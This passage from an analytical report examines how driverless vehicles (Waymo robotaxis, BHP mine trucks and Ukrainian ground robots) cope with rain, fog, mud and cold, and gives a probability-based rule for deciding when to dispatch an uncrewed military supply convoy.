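The restrictions did not prevent another stranding a month later. On May 20, a downpour in Atlanta trapped an empty car before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert, so a rule that waits for an official warning would have stopped the car too late. Waymo's own triggers had not taken effect either, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. In San Francisco on November 18, cars were again blocking flooded streets when Waymo suspended service at about 11 a.m., according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

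On other occasions, Waymo stopped service in response to a warning or forecast. A flash flood warning led it to stop the San Francisco fleet on December 25, 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Two days after the Atlanta stranding, it suspended service in four Texas cities because of the forecast, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*. On November 23, 2026, it stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., ahead of storms and unusually high tides, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

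Stopping early can leave a fleet idle in weather it could have handled. World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務* reports that by the time of the November 23 pause, forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of, though city officials still feared tidal flooding. When a forecast is too gloomy, a robotaxi company loses fares, but an army that holds back its convoys may leave soldiers short of ammunition.

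The restart rule is stricter than the stop rule in reverse. On November 18 the app told customers that service would resume "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", so a lull in the rain was not enough. Service resumed the next morning. Requiring both conditions keeps a fleet from starting and stopping with every shower, and would also suit a ford where the creek keeps rising after the rain ends.

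Where a vehicle stops also matters. The car in April failed to stop when it should have, and the Atlanta car stopped on the flooded road and got stuck. For an army truck, "stop at water" would be an incomplete instruction. The truck needs to stop before it reaches the water, and someone needs to have decided beforehand whether a truck already in the water should reverse out or continue to the far side.

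Waymo also filed two recalls in November 2026, in the same week as a storm suspension, but neither concerned the weather. One covered cars that entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving, and the other covered how cars respond to police and other emergency workers directing traffic by hand, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

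### How to stop a whole fleet

The best-documented test of a fleet-wide stop came from a power cut rather than bad weather. On December 20, 2025, traffic lights failed across much of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day, according to TaxiPoint. But the cars also sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, a check Waymo had introduced when its fleet was small. With so many lights out, requests surged, and the delays added to the traffic jams.

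Rain can suddenly overload the staff who support driverless trucks remotely. If one person supports 20 trucks and each needs a minute of help per hour, that person is busy for 20 minutes of every hour. If rain raises the need to 5 minutes per truck, the trucks generate 100 minutes of work an hour and the queue keeps growing. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition stops several vehicles at once. An army that sizes its remote staff from dry-weather trials could easily have too few people when it rains.

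Waymo then suspended service. CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), which reprints the company's own account, says that Waymo told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves so that they wouldn't all join the traffic at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, that many had stopped at junctions, and that tow-truck operators spent hours removing them. The mayor said that he had heard of cars blocking emergency vehicles and had phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets. The two accounts mostly describe different parts of the same night, but they show that an order to park works poorly for cars that have already stopped in the wrong place.

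Baidu has had the problem too. In April 2026, at least a hundred of its robotaxis stopped abruptly in traffic in a Chinese city, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026).

A company can reduce the damage from bad weather by having fewer vehicles out when it arrives. World Journal reports that during the November 18 storm, Waymo monitored the weather for hours and cut the number of cars in service. An army could likewise send only some of its trucks when the forecast is uncertain.

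### Driverless mine trucks on wet roads

Mines come closer to military conditions in that very heavy driverless trucks run there on unpaved roads. The mining company BHP began using them at its Jimblebar iron ore mine in Western Australia in 2013, and the mine's whole truck fleet was reportedly autonomous by the end of 2017. At about 11 p.m. on March 16, 2019, after heavy rain, two of the trucks collided on a haul road, but nobody was hurt. The empty truck was travelling at 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, according to *BHP blames heavy rains autonomous trucks crash*.

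In that account, both trucks lost traction. In AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*, the state's director of mine safety, relying on BHP's report to the regulator, said instead that the empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of the loaded one as a weather system moved through. His version is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and fits another BHP statement that one vehicle had slipped into the other.

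If so, the loaded truck's path may have been clear until the other truck slid into it, and detecting obstacles was not the main problem. Software that gives each truck its own path has to assume that the trucks can stay on their paths, which fails when a truck loses grip. Low speed reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, a truck needs about 8 m to brake from 14 km/h and 29 m from 27 km/h.

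The same encounter could happen on a supply route, where empty trucks coming back meet loaded trucks going out. On a slick road, a planner could send traffic in one direction at a time, or let trucks pass only where one can wait well clear of the other's path.

Mines generally manage wet roads by lowering speeds, closing ramps and scraping off mud. BHP blamed the collision at Jimblebar on rain that had damaged the road surface and said that operations resumed within hours, according to AMSJ's *Autonomous mining trucks collide at Jimblebar*. Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* reported that the regulator had confirmed it was looking into the collision, but it seems to have published no findings. Neither the regulator nor BHP appears to have disclosed what the trucks' sensors registered that night, whether the control system had detected wheel slip on earlier trips, or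 which rules changed afterwards.

The state's 2015 code of practice for autonomous mining mentioned suspending operations "during adverse weather" but gave no other guidance on heavy rain, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. That wording is as vague as the US Army's "all drivable weather conditions". A limit based on measured wheel slip would be more useful. For example, a controller could slow every truck on a ramp when one reports slip above a set level, and close the ramp if the next truck reports the same.

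Another Australian incident shows that driverless trucks can endanger the people sent to recover them after a safe stop. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* describes how two trucks at a mine stopped, as their rules required, when a communications trailer failed. Two operators went to recover them manually, and the trucks unexpectedly drove forward as the operators tried to board. A soldier approaching a stalled supply truck in fog needs a way to disable it from outside that doesn't depend on the failed communications link.

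### What an army can borrow

Central monitoring is worth copying, and it doesn't require video from every truck. One person could follow the gauge at the ford, the weather reports and the wheel-slip readings from all the convoys in a district, and when one convoy reports trouble, warn the next. These messages are short enough to get through on a weak link.

Written limits would also help, provided the army includes the numbers the companies leave out. It should record which software version the limits apply to, because a single release changed Aurora's limits for rain and fog.

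The power to stop every vehicle has to be handled more carefully in wartime. Someone with that authority has to be on duty at all hours. The order also has to include where each truck should go, because even five parked ammunition trucks are a target, while parked robotaxis are only a nuisance. An enemy who could forge the order might halt every convoy at once, so trucks would need a way to check that it was genuine.

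Other civilian advantages don't carry over to military convoys. Aurora drives the same highways repeatedly, and Waymo could close flood-prone streets to its cars after the San Antonio incident because it had detailed maps. An army may be using a foreign road for the first time. Kodiak is a partial exception. EVMagz reports that its oilfield trucks work without high-definition maps, but they also repeat their routes, and they drive on private land.

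Civilian fleets can also usually count on a data link, but an enemy can jam a convoy's link for hours. During that time, a truck might keep following weather limits that no longer fit the conditions. One remedy would be to store the limits on the truck with an expiry time. If no weather update arrived within, say, two hours, the truck would slow down and not cross any ford.

Armies would find the civilian fleets' freedom to wait the hardest thing to copy. A freight company can move a haul to a clearer day, and a passenger without a robotaxi can usually find another ride. If weather blocked an army's daily supply run 40% of the time, and each day's weather were independent of the last, it would block the runs on any two consecutive days 16% of the time. Bad weather tends to persist, so the real figure would be higher. A forward unit with one day's ammunition in reserve could not accept that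 risk, and would need larger stocks or another way to deliver supplies, such as soldiers driving the trucks.

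## What has Ukraine learned from sending robots through fog, mud and snow?

Ukrainian units use ground robots to supply soldiers who often can't wait for better weather. Most of these robots are small and teleoperated, and they travel alone or in small groups. Their missions are therefore better evidence about when to send a vehicle than about how well software drives or how a convoy stays together.

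The robots do this work because aerial drones have made it too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. In a belt about 30 km wide along the front, known as the kill zone, both sides watch from the air and attack almost anything that moves. Many of the attacks use first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot steers each one into its target using live video from its camera.

The BBC's *In Ukraine's 'kill-zone', robots are a lifeline to troops* describes a typical run. Soldiers loaded water, ammunition and fuel onto a Termit, a tracked robot that carries about 200 kg, and a van took it toward the front to save its battery. After dark, two soldiers rolled it out, and an operator several kilometres away steered it on remotely. If mud stops the van, the run can end before the robot has moved. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that remote control doesn't greatly reduce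 the number of people an army needs, but if the enemy destroys the robot, the operator survives.

Self-driving is still rare. UA.NEWS's *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports one unit's claim that its robot covered nearly 20 km without an operator intervening. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser to make a 3D model. Fresh snow or deep new ruts would make the route differ from such a model.

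### A count of successes

Ground robots carried out 7,511 logistics and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026). Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October. Most missions were simple supply runs. Robots handle at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, so the rescues that units film and publish are a small and unusual part of the work.

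Much of the growth came from more units taking part. Ukrinform's *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions* says the number of units reporting missions rose from 117 to 230 in five months. If 117 units ran the January missions and 230 ran the 14,059 missions in May, each unit averaged about 64 missions in January and 61 in May.

The monthly totals contain one faint sign that mud held the robots back in March, when the ground usually thaws. Missions per day rose by only 3% from February to March, but by at least 16% in every other month up to August. However, the ministry published no weather data with its counts, and a delay in deliveries could have had the same effect.

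The published totals leave out failed missions, so they can't show how often missions fail. Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and earn points they can spend on equipment, which gives them a good reason to record every success.

Evidence of failure comes from a few places with heavy fighting. The Insider's *Robots in arms* reports that logistics robots near Pokrovsk, a besieged city in eastern Ukraine, survived an average of two sorties. In November 2025 an officer of the 7th Corps told the BBC that one robot in three reached the city.

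The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites an officer who said that robots fail to arrive four times out of five in some conditions because of Russian drones and rough terrain. The same estimate probably appears in The Week's *Ukraine unleashes killer robots on the battlefield*, where it describes one battalion's attempts to evacuate wounded soldiers. The Lowy Institute also mentions a Termit robot that spent 88.5 hours on the move over 18 sorties in one month, or nearly five hours per sortie.

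These figures don't combine into one success rate, partly because "two sorties" is how long a robot lasts and "one in three" is how many arrive. Suppose 100 robots leave and the Russians destroy 50 of them, which fits an average life of two sorties. Then 33 arrive if all 50 are hit on the way out and mud stops another 17, but all 100 may have delivered their loads if the 50 are hit on the way home.

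The local figures also can't hold for the whole front, where the typical robot must do considerably better than those at Pokrovsk. If only one mission in five had succeeded in October, the 31,398 successes would imply about 126,000 failures. Even if each robot had lasted two sorties, the successful missions alone would have used up about 15,700 robots that month. Ukraine had signed contracts for a little over 20,000 robots in 2026, according to UNIAN (2026), citing a Business Insider report.

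An officer deciding whether to send a convoy would want to know what share of trips on similar roads in similar weather reached their destination. No Ukrainian authority appears to publish that figure.

### Fog as cover

Civilian fleets stop when visibility gets too poor, but a military vehicle may set out because visibility is poor. Conflict Intelligence Team, which studies the war from open sources, explains in *When the Fog of War Is Real* (2025) that fog, rain and strong wind greatly reduce what reconnaissance and strike drones can do. In late October 2025, thick fog let Russian troops bring vehicles into Pokrovsk, where they had previously infiltrated only on foot. The group concludes that supply now depends less on the state of the roads than on whether enemy drones spot the movement in time.

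Fog gives only partial cover, though. Near Dobropillia, north of Pokrovsk, Ukrainian reconnaissance sometimes spotted Russian columns late in bad weather, but most of the armoured vehicles still didn't reach their targets. Sensors on the ground may be one reason. Ukraine's 93rd Brigade says it placed ground robots behind Russian assault groups in fog and used them to find targets for FPV drones, which could fly low and strike at close range. DroneXL repeats the brigade's account but notes that Business Insider could not verify the footage.

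Fog also makes the operator's job harder. Operators in the 92nd Assault Brigade often lose satellite navigation to Russian jamming, so they steer with the help of video from a small aerial drone, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. The brigade's radio signal typically reaches about 7 km, and a small aircraft carrying a transmitter can extend this to 30 km. Weather that grounds the enemy's drones may therefore also leave the operator without the drone's video and, on a longer run, without a radio link to the robot.

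A commander of ground robots in the 5th Assault Brigade was more confident, saying in Meduza's *Bots on the ground* that they can be used "at any time of day and in any weather". He was comparing them with aerial drones, which can't fly in rain and may crash when they lose contact, whereas a ground robot can wait 15 minutes for the jamming to stop. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't show that a ground robot sent out in bad weather will arrive. Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* adds that a robot that loses its control link may go out of control instead of stopping, and is vulnerable either way.

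Whether fog helps depends on how much the ground slows the robot. Suppose that on a clear night drones attack a robot at random, on average once every four hours, and the trip takes two hours. The chance of finishing without an attack is

e^(−2/4) ≈ 61%

If fog halves the rate of attack but wet ground doubles the travel time to four hours, the chance is e^(−4/8), still 61%. Fog helps the robot only if it cuts the rate of attack by a larger factor than the wet ground lengthens the trip.

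### Mud, cold and bare trees

Ukraine's heavy black soil clogs a robot's running gear after rain and can leave it stuck. In Euromaidan Press' *“Future of war” meets Ukraine’s black soil*, a commander in the 108th Assault Battalion says that even short distances can take hours. He also says that many robots that do well in trials fail on their first real mission, which he blames on overheating electronics and weak components as well as mud.

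A remote driver gets little help from the robot's cameras. Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, by a retired US Marine who drove a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan, describes a mission in which the robot took nearly 40 minutes to inch down a shallow ravine. It had four cameras, but none clearly showed what its tracks were about to hit.

Mud also shortens a robot's range. According to the manual for a robot that the 33rd Mechanized Brigade uses, one charge lasts 20 km, but deep mud and snow drain the battery much faster. "We make it one way, and that's it," an operator says in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*. The crew then has to wait six to eight hours while the robot charges. If bad ground cut the range to 10 km, the robot could reach a position 6 km away but couldn't get back. Paved roads are difficult too, because the robot's metal tracks skid on asphalt as if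 it were ice.

Cold makes the battery problem worse. RBC-Ukraine's *Зима на фронте*, based on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers in late 2026, quotes an instructor's rough example of an aerial drone that flies for an hour in summer but only 40 minutes in winter on the same batteries. Charging a battery below freezing permanently damages it and can start a fire, so crews have to warm it indoors first. In ground robots, the cold weakens the battery while mud or snow makes the motors work harder.

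If a robot is left standing in mud after rain, its running gear can also freeze when the temperature drops, according to RBC-Ukraine. A robot that stops safely on a wet evening could therefore need to be recovered by morning.

Ice can weaken the radio link by forming on a robot's antenna, and can cover its camera. The Insider describes a winter evacuation in which three wounded soldiers riding on one robot cleared mud and ice from its camera and watched the sky for drones. A robot carrying only ammunition has nobody aboard to do this.

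Soldiers told RBC-Ukraine that a hard frost can help by firming up wet ground. Long, steady frosts are more likely in eastern Ukraine. Near the southern coast the temperature is often near freezing, so a route that is good today may be much worse after a thaw. Deep snow, a crust of ice or an obstacle under the snow can stop even a tracked robot.

The same frost makes robots easier to find. Thermal cameras often work better in dry, freezing air, and The Insider writes that a robot then appears as a bright red target. An officer in the 92nd Brigade told CEPA that robots are hard to detect because their electric motors give off little heat. Both could be right, since an electric robot is cooler than a diesel truck but warmer than a frozen field. Gurzuf Defence told RBC-Ukraine that snow also preserves tracks, and the trees that hide a robot in summer lose their leaves.

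Robots may therefore be easiest to spot on the nights when they can drive most easily. A clear, hard frost firms the ground but gives both sides good visibility. Fog during a thaw hides a robot, but the robot may get stuck in the mud.

Bad weather is sometimes the reason to send a robot. In February 2026 the 25th Airborne Brigade judged the weather near Pokrovsk too risky for evacuation by ordinary vehicle and sent a robot through the mud. By the brigade's account, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian ground drone takes direct FPV hit* (2026), the robot survived a direct hit and brought out two wounded soldiers in a six-hour mission. The alternative was a crewed vehicle that would have struggled even more in the same weather.

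It is still unclear how well the newest robots cope with mud. Manufacturers advertise bigger wheels, stronger tracks and longer range. Oleksandr Yabchanka, who heads robotic systems in the Da Vinci Wolves battalion, said in autumn 2026 that his side could only now judge how much the robots had improved since the previous autumn (reported by UNIAN). He said that working in mud is completely different from working on dry land in summer.

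### An evacuation put off for a night

In a warehouse near the Kharkiv front, a team from the 92nd Assault Brigade debated whether to send a robot for a wounded soldier. CEPA reports that casualties there wait a week on average. Some wait a month, and some have died waiting. Sending people is also dangerous. Earlier, a drone killed the driver of an armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty, and six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same person.

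The team decided not to go that night. The next night it sent a robot, which brought back the wounded man and another soldier whom a Russian drone had injured.

CEPA doesn't say why the evacuation was delayed, so the delay isn't evidence that the team was waiting for better weather. A supply robot the team sent on the first night reached the front line in less than an hour, so whatever delayed the evacuation did not stop all driving in the area.

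A unit may reasonably demand better odds of arrival when a robot carries a casualty than when it carries cargo. In August 2025 Yabchanka described evacuation by robot as a last resort, because a breakdown leaves a wounded soldier in the open, in view of Russian drones and far from help (UNIAN's *Не под силу и храбрейшим пехотинцам*). If a robot carrying water breaks down, the unit can send another load, provided the soldiers at the front can hold out.

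Success on the second night doesn't prove that waiting was right. An attempt on the first night might also have worked, and the soldier could have died during the extra day. But the team made good use of the delay by sending a less critical load and reconsidering the evacuation a day later.

Its commander also described a mission that he thought should have failed. While navigating for another unit, he helped guide a robot carrying a casualty along 1.7 km of road in the kill zone. The trip took two and a half hours because the robot relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service, and the connection dropped every five metres. He blamed trees and jamming for Starlink's poor reliability, not the weather. He estimated the mission's chance of success at about 5 in 100 and credited luck.

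Some units keep trying. In November 2025 the 1st Medical Battalion rescued a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. According to CBS News' *Robot rescues Ukrainian soldier trapped 33 days behind Russian lines*, six attempts had failed before the seventh succeeded. If each attempt had an independent one-in-five chance of success, the chance of at least one success in seven would be 79%. But mines and waiting drones had stopped two of the earlier attempts, and the next robot could meet the same ones. When failures share a cause, changing the route or the hour may help more than repeating the same trip.

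### When one robot goes to fetch another

While the 92nd Brigade's supply robot was driving home, its operators spotted one of their broken-down robots on the road. They sent "Mr. Hook", a Termit with a hook welded on, to collect it. The stranded robot weighed nearly 270 kg with its load. After several attempts the driver caught it with the hook, and both robots got back to the van.

Sending one robot to rescue another can also lose the rescuer. In Ukrainska Pravda's *The Ukrainian military is set to receive 15,000 combat robots this year* (2025), a commander describes a robot that got stuck in mud. His unit sent another robot with a winch to free it. The Russians destroyed the winch robot, but the stuck one got away.

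Sending a second robot to recover a stuck one of equal value makes sense only if the chance of saving the first is greater than the chance of losing the second. Near Pokrovsk, where about half of sorties may have ended in a loss, those chances would have been equal at best. More risk is justified when the stuck robot is carrying a casualty. In October 2026, a robot called Gimli bogged down in an open field while carrying a wounded soldier of the 58th Brigade. A smaller robot called Ardal pulled it out, according to UA.NEWS's *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*, and the whole operation took more than six hours.

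People often have to help stuck or damaged robots. The 91st Anti-Tank Battalion used a large robot to collect a damaged one, but a soldier went with it into the danger zone to load the wreck (UA.NEWS, *Ukrainian troops evacuated a damaged ground robot using another ROV*). Soldiers in the 33rd Brigade walk several kilometres under threat of drone attack to free a bogged robot, and one crew had to clean off mud every two metres. Near the Russian border in November 2026, two local cyclists pulled out a stuck robot with a rope (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border*).

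So a robot run can still end with soldiers on foot in the kill zone, trying to recover a stuck robot. The commander should decide before departure whether anyone will go after the robot if it gets stuck. Otherwise a crew short of robots may feel obliged to try.

Most of these stories come from the units themselves, and a unit is more likely to publish a successful recovery than a failed one. The stories also involve light machines, and no small robot could drag a loaded ten-wheeled truck out of the mud.

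### Who can afford to lose a robot

The 92nd Brigade's robots cost about $10,000 each. Ukraine pays around $340,000 in compensation for each soldier killed, which The Insider calculates would buy and deploy about 35 robots. Even on financial grounds alone, losing several robots is better than losing one soldier.

In 2024, Ukrainian special forces raided the Russian-held Kinburn Spit by sea. In July 2026, Ukraine sent a robot instead of soldiers, carrying it there on an unmanned boat, according to *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026).

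Not every Ukrainian unit treats its robots as disposable. The 33rd Brigade is short of robots and batteries, so losing a robot delays the next delivery. The 25th Brigade calls its robots "brothers-in-arms" and says it doesn't leave damaged ones behind (Levytska (2026), in *Ukrainian troops post video of damaged ground robot being evacuated*). Recovering damaged machines can also provide spare parts, which the 93rd Brigade takes even from ruined drones.

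Russian commanders have reportedly been more reluctant to risk their robots. Alexei Chadayev, who heads a Russian drone developer, said they fear losing expensive, slow equipment to Ukrainian drones. The Insider writes that it is easier for a commander to risk a soldier's life than a valuable machine. Price alone doesn't explain this, because by the same outlet's figures, a Russian Kuryer robot costs roughly $14,000 without its equipment, and the payment for a dead soldier would buy 15 to 17 of them. Chadayev has an interest in the matter, since his proposed remedies include mass production, which could benefit a developer.

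Ukrainian figures suggest that any such reluctance has limits. Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026) cites Ukraine's defence ministry as saying that its drone units destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between the start of 2026 and November 23. The monthly number fell from 460 in January to 215 in March, after many Russian units lost access to Starlink, and rose to 511 in August. Russia must be sending out many robots to lose about 500 a month, so Chadayev's complaint may fit the spring better than the autumn.

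The ministry is counting its own side's successes, however, and independent totals are far lower. The ministry counted 968 Russian robots hit in the first three months of 2026 alone. Two groups that count only losses visible in published photos and videos had recorded 71 Russian and 207 Ukrainian robots by April 1. Many losses never appear in public footage, and a robot that the ministry counts as disabled may later return to service, so the true number of Russian losses probably lies between the ministry's count and the independent one.

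A US transport unit could end up in a situation more like that of Russian commanders than Ukrainian ones. It will have few robotic trucks at first, and each will cost far more than a Termit. An officer who expects trouble for losing one may hold it back on a muddy day and send soldiers in an ordinary truck instead.

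## How much risk is worth taking when nobody is aboard?

A Ukrainian commander may send out a $10,000 robot that has a poor chance of arriving, while a US officer with five of the Army's first robotic trucks may hesitate to send one with a much better chance. Both could be right, because the decision depends on what the delivery is worth, what would be lost if it failed and what else the commander could do. A short formula can combine these three factors.

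### A rule for departure

Let p be the chance that the run arrives. V is the value of delivering the load now, L is the value of the vehicles and cargo, and R is the expected harm of recovery, mainly to the people who would go out to fetch a stranded truck. W is the value of waiting, or of whatever else the officer could do instead. If a failed run costs both L and R, the officer should send the convoy when

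pV − (1 − p)(L + R) ≥ W

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of arrival that justifies leaving:

p ≥ (W + L + R) / (V + L + R)

The values in this table are only illustrative. With soldiers in the cabs, a failure also carries a crew loss, which is added to the top and bottom of the fraction alongside L and R.

| Illustration | V | L | R | W | Crew loss | Lowest acceptable chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
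| Urgent load, nothing gained by waiting | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Waiting until noon is a fair option | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 50% |
| Dangerous recovery | 10 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 41% |
| Soldiers in the cabs | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 84% |

Taking the soldiers out of the cabs lowers the required chance of success from 84% to 17%, which is the basic argument for taking bigger risks with unmanned trucks. But if the convoy has a fair chance of being able to go at noon instead, the required chance rises to 50%, even though the trucks, road and fog are the same.

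An officer can estimate W in the same way as the value of leaving now. Suppose a noon delivery has a 75% chance of arriving but would be worth only 6, because the forward unit would have spent the morning short of ammunition. Then W is 0.75 × 6 − 0.25 × 2 = 4.

The rule assumes that a failure at seven also rules out the noon run. If the officer has spare trucks and could still try at noon, the requirement becomes

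p ≥ (L + R) / (V − W + L + R)

With W at 4, it falls from 50% to 25%. Spare trucks therefore justify riskier departures, as long as a truck stranded on the first attempt isn't blocking the road.

### Bystanders, capture and the enemy

A truck can hit a civilian on a run that arrives as well as on one that fails. The expected harm to bystanders, B, therefore counts against leaving in both cases:

p ≥ (W + B + L + R) / (V + L + R)

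Suppose the officer values the harm of a fatal collision at 500. On an empty road, where the chance of such a collision is 1 in 1,000, B is 0.5 and the required chance of arrival rises from 17% to 21%. If families are fleeing along the road in the fog and the chance of a fatal collision is 1 in 100, B is 5 and the required chance of arrival is 58%. Once B reaches 10, even a certain arrival does no more good than harm. The law of war also requires feasible precautions to spare civilians, however badly the forward unit needs the load.

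Capture makes a failure worse, because the enemy may gain the ammunition, the radio and the software. If one failure in five ended in a capture worth 10 to the enemy, the average loss from a failure would rise by 2, and the required chance of success would rise from 17% to 29%. A truck that can erase its own data would reduce that loss, but the enemy would still get the ammunition.

Enemy action also changes p, and bad weather that makes driving harder can make an attack less likely to succeed. The danger of attack led the US Army to seek a supply robot in April 2026, in a notice that called any movement near the front "highly vulnerable" (Peck, 2026, *US Army seeks ‘last mile’ robot for medevac and resupply*). Suppose the trucks have a 95% chance of driving the route successfully in clear weather and a 60% chance of escaping attack, for a combined 57% chance of arrival. In fog, the driving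 chance might fall to 80% while the chance of escaping attack rose to 85%, for a combined 68%. Waiting for the fog to clear would then delay the load and make it less likely to arrive. On a road beyond the enemy's reach, the same fog would cut the chance of arrival from 95% to 80%.

R also depends on the weather, but at the time of recovery, a few hours later. If a truck bogs down at eight in thick fog and the recovery crew arrives at noon under a clear sky, the crew will have no fog to hide them.

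Some "unmanned" runs still have people aboard. In leader-follower driving, two soldiers ride in the lead truck. If a loss of 50 represents ten people in the cabs, two people represent a loss of 10, and the required chance of success would rise from 17% to 55%. The robot in the Army's notice must also be able to carry at least two casualties, so it may need better odds for the trip home than for the trip out, unless the wounded are likely to die if they stay.

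### What the convoy has to achieve

So far p has been the chance that "the run" arrives, but five trucks can arrive in part. If each has a 95% chance and their failures are independent, the chance that all five arrive is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

The chance that at least four arrive is

0.95⁵ + 5 × 0.95⁴ × 0.05 ≈ 98%

If the only risk is a shared one, such as a flooded ford, either all five trucks arrive or none do. Real convoys fall between this case and one where each truck fails independently. The middle column below assumes a 3% chance that something stops the whole convoy, with independent failures making up the rest of each truck's 5% risk.

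| Result | Independent failures | Some shared risk | One common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five arrive | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| At least four arrive | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| None arrives | 1 in 3.2 million | 3% | 5% |

In every column, each truck has a 95% chance of arriving, so a planner who reports only that figure leaves out what the commander most needs to know, which is how likely the trucks are to fail together. If the five trucks carry parts of one bridge that is useless unless all of them arrive, shared risk helps because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs. If they carry ammunition and any two loads would get the forward unit through the day, the danger is a single cause that stops every truck.

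The officer can reduce the risk of losing the whole convoy by splitting it. Suppose two trucks leave at seven and three at noon, and each group has an independent 95% chance of arriving whole and is otherwise lost. The chance that nothing arrives falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance that everything arrives falls from 95% to about 90%. This works only if the groups face different hazards, since a rising creek that both must cross could stop both.

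The last truck is also usually worth less than the first. Suppose the first load to arrive is worth 4, the next 3, and the others 1.5, 1 and 0.5, for the same total of 10. If each truck's share of L and R is 0.4, a truck carrying the only load is worth sending if it has at least a 9% chance of arriving. A fifth truck needs a 44% chance if the other four are sure to arrive. On a doubtful road, it can make sense to send two trucks and hold back three, even when the rule favours sending the whole convoy.

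A decoy draws attention away from the vehicle carrying the load, so its own chance of arriving matters much less. Overland AI reports that during the month four driverless vehicles spent with an Army brigade in Louisiana, soldiers used one as a decoy to reduce the risk to another that was carrying supplies to a sniper team.

Recovery is also harder when one cause stops several trucks at once. If a recovery vehicle needs two hours per truck, one stuck truck spends two hours in the open, but five take ten hours to clear and spend a total of 30 truck-hours in the open. The blackout that stalled Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco in December 2025 had this effect. People had to move about 60 cars off the roads by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, according to GSMinfo's summary of a Fast Company investigation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator,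 argued in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that the government should require backup remote staff for such failures.

Waiting can disable a vehicle. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, traffic in a San Francisco park stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Trucks queueing behind a blocked ford could likewise run down their batteries or fuel by keeping their heaters and computers on.

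### Where the chance of arrival comes from

The formula needs a value for p, and no army can look one up. A forecast supplies part of it. If fog has a 60% chance of lasting all morning, and the trucks have a 70% chance of arriving in fog and 90% without it, then

p = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78%

The 70% and the 90% have to come from trials and earlier runs, and even a perfect record leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of 100 runs without a failure is (1 − f)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives f of about 3%, so a hundred clean runs rule out only failure rates above 3%, at 95% confidence. The rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. It works for samples of more than about 30. For ten clean runs, the exact limit is 26%.

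*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the search was before trusting a report of zero harm. The same question applies to reports of failure-free truck runs. If a safety driver took the wheel twice during such a run, it might have failed with nobody aboard.

An officer needs less evidence when the required chance of arrival is lower. At 95% confidence, two straight successes are enough to rule out an arrival rate below 17%, five to rule out one below 50%, and 18 to rule out one below the 84% required with soldiers in the cabs. Those successes have to come from similar conditions, though. Fog or no fog, dry, wet or thawing ground, day or night, and loaded or empty vehicles make 24 combinations, and 18 runs in each would total 432.

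Insisting on 95% confidence would be too cautious for a single urgent run. After ten straight successes, an officer who initially treated every possible arrival rate as equally likely would put the chance of the next arrival at 11 in 12, or 92%. The 95% lower limit is 74%. If the run requires 84%, the best estimate is high enough to justify going, but the lower limit is not. The rule for departure is based on average results, so the best estimate is the right one to use. The lower limit is more useful for approving a truck for hundreds of runs, because an error would affect all of them.

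These calculations all assume that the runs are independent, which is doubtful for convoys. A hundred truck trips may be 20 convoys of five, each travelling one road on one day. If the trucks in a convoy tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is closer to 20 trials than to 100, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3% toward 14%. Salako and Zhao (2022) similarly note in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a sudden change in driving conditions could make an autonomous vehicle fail several times in a row. They found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless and sometimes leads to overconfidence.

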